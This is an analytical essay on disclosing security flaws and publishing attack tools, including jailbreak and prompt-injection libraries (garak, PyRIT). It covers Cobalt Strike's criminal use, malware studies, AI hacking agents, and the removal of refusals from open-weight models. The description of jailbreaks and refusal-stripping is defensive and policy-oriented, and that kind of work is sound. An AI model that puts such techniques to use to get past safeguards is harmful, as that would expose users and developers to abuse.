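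The CVE Program has also let OpenAI and Anthropic assign CVE identifiers to some of the flaws that their models find in other people's software, but not to flaws in the models themselves. Under the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for an initial six months, a person has to validate each finding, and the company should propose a fix where it can. The companies can't assign identifiers to flaws in the products of vendors that are themselves numbering authorities. The program suggests concentrating on important software that others neglect, including products whose bug bounties have closed.

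Bounties are vulnerable to the flood of reports because they reward people for sending them. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports a month, 20 of them are valid, and each report takes an hour to check. The vendor spends five hours checking reports for each real flaw. If AI increases this to 1,000 reports and 50 are valid, the vendor learns about more flaws but spends 20 hours checking reports for each one. It can charge a small fee per report or accept reports only from people with a good record, but either would also keep out some newcomers who have found real flaws.

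An AI reporting system could face the same problem on a larger scale. In the prompt injection competition, 8,648 attacks succeeded. If participants had reported each one to all nine developers, the developers would have received nearly 78,000 reports in total, more than the number of CVE identifiers expected for all of 2026. FLARE-AI would make reporting to many developers at once easy. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse automatic distribution if it lacked proper controls, and a service that doesn't keep reports would have difficulty detecting duplicates.

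Most of those attacks were presumably variations on a smaller number of tricks, but it is hard to say how many. The CVE Program counts two software flaws separately if developers can fix one without fixing the other. That test is hard to apply to a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock when the request is written as a scene from a play, and also when it is written in Welsh. Retraining might stop both jailbreaks or only one, and the developer may not know until it has tried. When an authority is unsure whether two flaws have separate fixes, the rules call for a single identifier. A chatbot could therefore end up with one identifier for all its jailbreaks, which would stay open for as long as anyone could find another. A customer who looked it up couldn't tell whether the developer had blocked a particular jailbreak.

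## What published hacking tools show about releasing AI attack libraries

For decades, security researchers have published programs that carry out attacks. Anyone deciding whether to release a program that jailbreaks chatbots can look at who used these older tools and what defenders gained from them.

### Tools that testers and criminals share

A company that wants to know how well its network would withstand an attack can hire a "red team", specialists who break in with permission and then explain how they did it. Red teams use offensive security tools like these:

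| Tool | What a red team uses it for | How people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Checking whether an attacker could really exploit a known vulnerability | Free and open-source, with a paid version |
| Mimikatz | Showing how far an intruder could get with the passwords and other credentials on one Windows computer | Free and open-source |
| Cobalt Strike | Imitating an intruder who is already inside a network and controls computers there remotely | A commercial product from the company Fortra |

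Cobalt Strike can also draw on the other two, according to MITRE's *Cobalt Strike* (2017).

The damaged X-ray image exploits only one flaw, but published tools are usually broader. Happe and Cito (2025) point out in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* that these tools often automate a whole technique. Mimikatz, for example, exploits the way Windows handles credentials, so Microsoft couldn't stop it by correcting one line of code.

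### Free development for criminals, or training for defenders

In *Security community tools help intruders*, Richard Bejtlich argues against giving hacking tools away. Defenders try to make break-ins expensive, and intruders used to have to spend money developing their own tools. Security researchers now do that work for free, so techniques that only a few elite groups could use become available to ordinary criminals, who attack far more targets.

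Free tools also make intruders harder to identify. The Daily Swig (2020) describes how Turla, a sophisticated hacking group, used Metasploit for the first stage of its break-ins. If an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have downloaded.

Researchers often reply that they are only recreating what the best attackers already have. Bejtlich doubts this, because public researchers are now as good as most elite groups or better. Investigators often find those groups using public tools, and can't tell whether the groups had equivalent tools of their own.

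Supporters of publication can point to Mimikatz. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?*, scriptjunkie's summary of the arguments on both sides, credits it with prompting a series of Windows protections. These eventually led to Credential Guard, which isolates credentials from an intruder who controls the rest of the computer. A private report to Microsoft might not have achieved this, since the company had to change a design rather than fix a mistake. But attackers could use Mimikatz while defenders waited for the new design. It became a staple of government-backed break-ins almost immediately after its release, according to IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*.

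Published attacks also give defenders something to test with. JKU's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, a post by someone who builds defences, explains that many defenders can't write a working exploit even from a detailed description. With a published exploit, they can check whether a patch has reached every computer and whether a later version has brought the flaw back. The post favours publication only after the vendor has had reasonable time to patch. It also warns that an exploit can fail for unrelated reasons, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the flaw is gone.

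Bejtlich accepts that these arguments have some merit, and sees no point in asking researchers to keep their tools private. He would like them to publish advice on detecting and blocking each new tool when they release it. This would be an easy improvement, although it would do little for organisations with nobody to read the advice.

As with AI research, much of the dispute is about what attackers and defenders would have had anyway.

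### Which tools turned up in malware

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, observed in *VB2020* (2020) that there was very little evidence for either view. Litvak tried to supply some by searching malware for published tools.

Source code leaves characteristic patterns in the program compiled from it. In *The OST map*, Litvak describes compiling each tool with various settings to collect its patterns, then searching for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples.

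ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) puts the total at 129 tools. The Daily Swig describes 80 that Litvak checked through their code and 29 more that he traced through security companies' reports, for a total of 109. Neither article explains the difference.

Attackers ranging from petty criminals to government-backed groups had used the tools. They most often took code for "memory injection", which runs one program inside another's memory, and tools for controlling a victim's computer remotely. Mimikatz dominated among tools for moving from one computer to the next.

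Tools for stealing credentials were the exception. Litvak thought malware writers ignored the published ones because underground forums offered better tools. Publishing these tools probably added little to what criminals already had. Mimikatz also extracts credentials, but Litvak put it in a different category, where attackers clearly did want the free tool.

Attackers also rarely adopted tools that took a lot of understanding to use, even powerful ones. Litvak therefore advised researchers to make their tools more complicated or, if they couldn't, to include odd values that defenders would recognise. Mimikatz's author did this by making its forged login tickets valid for ten years by default, far longer than normal.

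Attackers who copy code from published libraries run a risk, because defenders can search for that code. Intezer's *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (2020) explains how, and notes that very few legitimate programs contain these libraries. In June 2020, Intezer used this method to find tools belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, that antivirus programs had almost entirely missed.

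Intezer also found that mentions of open-source attack tools had risen steadily since 2015 across thousands of reports from security companies. Some of the rise may have come from companies writing more reports or getting better at recognising the tools.

Litvak's map is good evidence that attackers save work by using published tools, but it can't show how many break-ins would have failed without them. Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits of publication were also missing. He was most doubtful about the all-in-one tools for controlling other people's computers, since they provide everything an attacker needs for the next intrusion.

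### Exploit code before and after the patch

A larger study from 2021 looked at exploit code for individual flaws. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* covers almost 60,000 flaws that received CVE identifiers from 2017 to 2020, with scanning and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. The researchers wanted to know what happens when somebody publishes exploit code before the vendor has released a patch. They tested three hypotheses:

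| Hypothesis | What they found |
|---|---|
| Early code leads customers to fix the flaw sooner | Customers took 112 days to fix half of the installations when the code came first, and 97 days when the patch did |
| Early code helps defenders detect attacks sooner | Detection rules tended to appear later when the code came first |
| Early code helps attackers start sooner | Attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the code came first |

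The second hypothesis matters because an apparent rise in early attacks could mean only that defenders had got better at noticing them. For 17% of the flaws, defenders recorded an attack on the first day that security products had a rule for detecting one, so some of those attacks may have begun earlier without being noticed. But attacks on that first day made up less than 0.2% of all attack activity.

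The 98-day figure is provisional. An earlier edition of the study, which had less data, put it at 47 days, and the researchers expected it to keep growing the longer they observed.

They also compared flaws with and without published code, whenever the code came out. Among flaws that attackers exploited, the third or so with published code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. But most flaws with published code had no recorded attacks. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of all the flaws, and 1.3% had both code and recorded attacks, so attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with published code, compared with about 2.6% of the others.

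Kenna and Cyentia tested only two other explanations for the earlier attacks, although they wrote that they had ruled out all of the alternatives. The study is observational, so the flaws in each group may have differed in other ways. Researchers and criminals are both drawn to easily exploited flaws in popular products, so these flaws would attract more code and more attacks even if publishing the code had no effect. Sometimes attacks come first and prompt somebody to publish code.

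The 15-day difference in repair times is especially unreliable because a slightly different mix of products in the two groups could easily explain it. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, but about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and in products from SAP, a supplier of business software.

Kenna commissioned the study and supplied much of the data. Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it had a commercial interest in showing that exploit code is a warning sign. The result could still be right, but it would be more convincing if someone without that interest had replicated it.

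The main finding is evidence against publishing exploit code before a patch, not against publishing it at all. The researchers did extend their conclusion to "publicly releasing them at all" in an aside, but this relies on the 15-fold comparison, which differences between the flaws could easily skew. They advised other researchers to coordinate with vendors and leave more time between the patch and the exploit. They praised Project Zero for adding 30 days for this purpose, but Project Zero dropped that extra period in November 2026.

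### Selling only to approved buyers

A researcher worried about misuse could sell a tool to approved customers instead of giving it away. Companies that sell tools like Cobalt Strike often check buyers' backgrounds, according to Happe and Cito.

This didn't keep Cobalt Strike away from criminals, who began downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces in the mid-2010s. The UK's National Crime Agency explains that legal copies came with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the tool. By 2020 Cobalt Strike and Metasploit were the most common tools on the servers that attackers use to control infected computers, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Cobalt Strike was no less attractive to criminals than Metasploit, even though Metasploit was free and unrestricted.

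In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft says attackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that government-backed groups from Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used them.

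Fortra later had some success in removing the pirated copies. In March 2023 a US court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a health-industry group to act against the servers behind the attacks. In one week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency and its partners targeted 690 instances of the software and took down 593. Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% over two years. Taking down a copy after it was detected took less than a week on average in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide.

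Other companies' figures are less dramatic. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the attack-tool servers it detected in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024, partly because the company tracked more kinds of tools. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) linked over 6,000 internet addresses to Cobalt Strike during 2025, more than to any other tool.

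These figures don't disprove Fortra's claim, because they mostly cover a later period and Recorded Future's include legitimate testing. But Fortra was reporting on its own product, and Cobalt Strike remained popular after the crackdown.

Attackers can also switch tools. Bridewell identifies Sliver, a free, open-source tool, as the leading alternative to Cobalt Strike. Sliver's license lets anyone use it, so its developers can't ask a court to remove unlicensed copies, although police can still seize a server used for crime. Restricting sales of Cobalt Strike didn't stop criminals from getting it, but it left a company with the legal rights, the money and a commercial reason to pursue them.

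### AI tools that attack ordinary computers

People have started to build similar tools around AI models. HexStrike AI connects AI agents to more than 150 existing security tools, and its website presents it as a way to speed up authorised testing (The Hacker News, 2025). The security company Check Point soon reported that criminals were trying to misuse it, but much of the evidence was talk. According to SC Media, people on criminal forums discussed using HexStrike on newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products, which doesn't prove that they broke into any systems.

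There is firmer evidence for CyberStrikeAI, another open-source tool. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* identified 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks* reports that one of them had communicated with Fortinet firewalls hacked in a campaign that compromised hundreds. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker used CyberStrikeAI to carry out the campaign. The network records link the tool to the attacker, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the work it did.

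Another attacker used public tools in an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, a case that MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020) now lists as an example. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of 2026, AI mostly helped attackers with existing malware and methods, and that fully autonomous attacks weren't typical.

Academic researchers have built AI hacking tools too. Happe and Cito reviewed papers on 15 prototypes to see how their developers justified the work. Thirteen of the 15 discussed ethics, and ten had released code. Nine argued that the work would help defenders prepare, but only three offered specific advice on detecting such attacks or had a tool that suggested repairs. By Bejtlich's standard, most left out what would have been most useful to defenders.

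Some of the reassurances were also weak. One team reported that its system let AI models complete attacks on five out of ten realistic test networks, but argued in its ethics section that the system could do only limited harm because it had just five exploits. The team also withheld its code while disclosure was under way. Happe and Cito questioned whom it could be disclosing anything to, since it had tested only on artificial networks.

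The researchers disagreed about releasing code. Fang and colleagues, who built several of the prototypes, withheld the details of an agent that hacks websites because they thought the harm from release would outweigh the benefits. The Cybench team published the code for its AI hacking tests so that others could check the results and build on them. Happe and Cito lean towards release. They recommend reporting specific flaws to vendors first, but think general AI hacking tools can be published like other testing tools, with a human approving dangerous steps. They helped write three of the 16 papers in their review, so they were partly judging their own practice.

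### Libraries that attack AI models

Other programs attack the AI models themselves. NVIDIA's garak is a free scanner that sends a language model many prompts designed to cause known kinds of failure, such as jailbreaks and leaks of private data. It then reports how often the prompts succeed. A company choosing a model for a customer-service assistant might run garak on several candidates.

Microsoft designed PyRIT for more specialised red teams. They can use it to have one model write attacks on another, adapt them over a long conversation and score the replies. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, is for researchers and developers working on systems such as image classifiers. It includes defences as well as attacks, which is close to what Bejtlich wanted.

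A defender's options depend on the problem the tests find. Suppose a bank tests its assistant and finds that 3% of attempts to extract another customer's details succeed. The bank can't retrain the model because another company owns it, but it can limit the assistant's access to the logged-in customer's account. A successful jailbreak would then reveal nothing about other customers. Like Credential Guard, this design change protects against a whole class of attacks.

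Suppose users can prompt a bank's AI assistant to give bad investment advice. The advice comes from the model, so limiting its access to accounts wouldn't help. The bank could add a filter, try another model or report the problem to the developer, but none of these is likely to stop the bad advice completely.

The developer can train the model to refuse the library's prompts, which may help, but the model might learn to recognise those particular prompts without learning to refuse similar ones. Tests using the library would then show a large improvement, even though an attacker could get past the model's refusals by slightly rewording the prompts. Defenders therefore need to keep adding new attacks to the library, because an outdated one can give them false confidence.

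Repairs are also harder to test in language models than in software. The JKU post's warning about failed exploits applies even more to language models, because the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A developer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

These libraries have no public record of misuse comparable to Cobalt Strike's, but misuse would be hard to see. Litvak could detect attackers' use of published tools because they had copied the code into their malware. Someone who uses PyRIT to jailbreak a chatbot sends only text, which the chatbot's developer can see but outside researchers normally can't. Someone who uses it on a downloaded model may leave no evidence.

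The defensive benefits are hard to measure for a similar reason. A developer may use a library to find and fix hundreds of problems before release without telling anyone. It would be useful to know how often these tests lead developers to change a model, and whether the changes also work against attacks outside the library.

Many criminals may not need a jailbreak library, because they can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. Seger and colleagues pointed out that safeguards are easier to remove once a model's weights are public. Criminals likewise already had good alternatives to the credential-stealing tools in Litvak's study. A library of jailbreaks mainly adds access to stronger hosted models, which are usually some months ahead of open-weight ones. That access could be important to someone attacking a well-defended company, but much less so to a spammer.

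Developers of hosted models can also stop misuse more directly than Fortra could, because an attack on a hosted chatbot has to go through the developer's own service. The developer can look for prompts from known libraries and close the accounts that send them. Fortra needed a court order and help from internet companies to disconnect pirated copies of its product. The developer has to screen accounts carefully, or it will also ban the researchers who are testing its model.

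In other ways, the software precedent makes AI attack libraries look worse. Kenna and Cyentia found the most harm when exploit code came out before a patch, and a general method for jailbreaking models may never be fully patched. The same attack may also work on other companies' models. Kenna and Cyentia's 98-day figure doesn't apply to AI, because it describes attacks on flaws that vendors could patch, but the lack of a complete patch is still a good reason for caution.

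The developer of an attack library can release its parts separately. The program that runs tests and scores the answers is useful even with old attacks, and most of the danger comes from new attacks that still work. The organisers of the prompt injection competition similarly published their test software but only 95 of the successful attacks. New attacks could go to the affected developers first and into the public library later. This follows the better part of the software precedent, but somebody still has to decide how long to wait when no patch is coming.

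### When published techniques become training data

Patrick Fussell, who leads IBM's attack simulation team, thinks AI has changed the old argument about publishing tools. He believes the value of sharing techniques among professionals usually outweighs the harm, but he isn't sure this will stay true for much longer.

Defenders used to have some time after a researcher published an attack technique, because less experienced attackers had to read the explanation carefully, set up a practice network and work through the failures. Fussell argues that AI models shorten this delay. Developers train many models on internet text that includes security researchers' posts, code and conference talks, so someone who has never read the explanation can ask a model to help carry out the attack.

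He expects researchers to move their newest work into private groups, and says there are early signs of this. Some conference speakers already describe a technique without releasing all the code, and some developers give new tools only to people they know. Private sharing should keep techniques useful to professional red teams for longer. But newcomers would find it harder to learn, and security companies that build detection rules from public research would need private sources.

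Fussell offers no measurements, and training may not be the most important way for models to learn about a technique. An agent that can search the web can read about a technique on the day somebody publishes it, long before a developer trains a new model. Keeping a post out of training data would achieve little if the post stayed online. Sharing it only in private groups would keep it out of both training data and search results, but only until a member leaked it or somebody else published the same idea.

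His argument does weaken Litvak's advice to make tools complicated. In 2020, attackers tended to avoid tools they didn't understand. Now they can ask a model to explain the code, adapt it and fix the errors, so complexity deters them less. Litvak's map may therefore underestimate how many tools attackers would adopt today.

Published attacks on AI models can also become training data for the models they target. A developer can use a public collection of jailbreaks to teach its next model to refuse them, while an attacker can use the same collection to train a model that writes new ones. Sharing the collection only within a private group would keep it from that attacker, but also from developers outside the group. The largest AI companies would probably be invited to join, but a hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers probably wouldn't, and it may have no other way to learn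 about the attacks.
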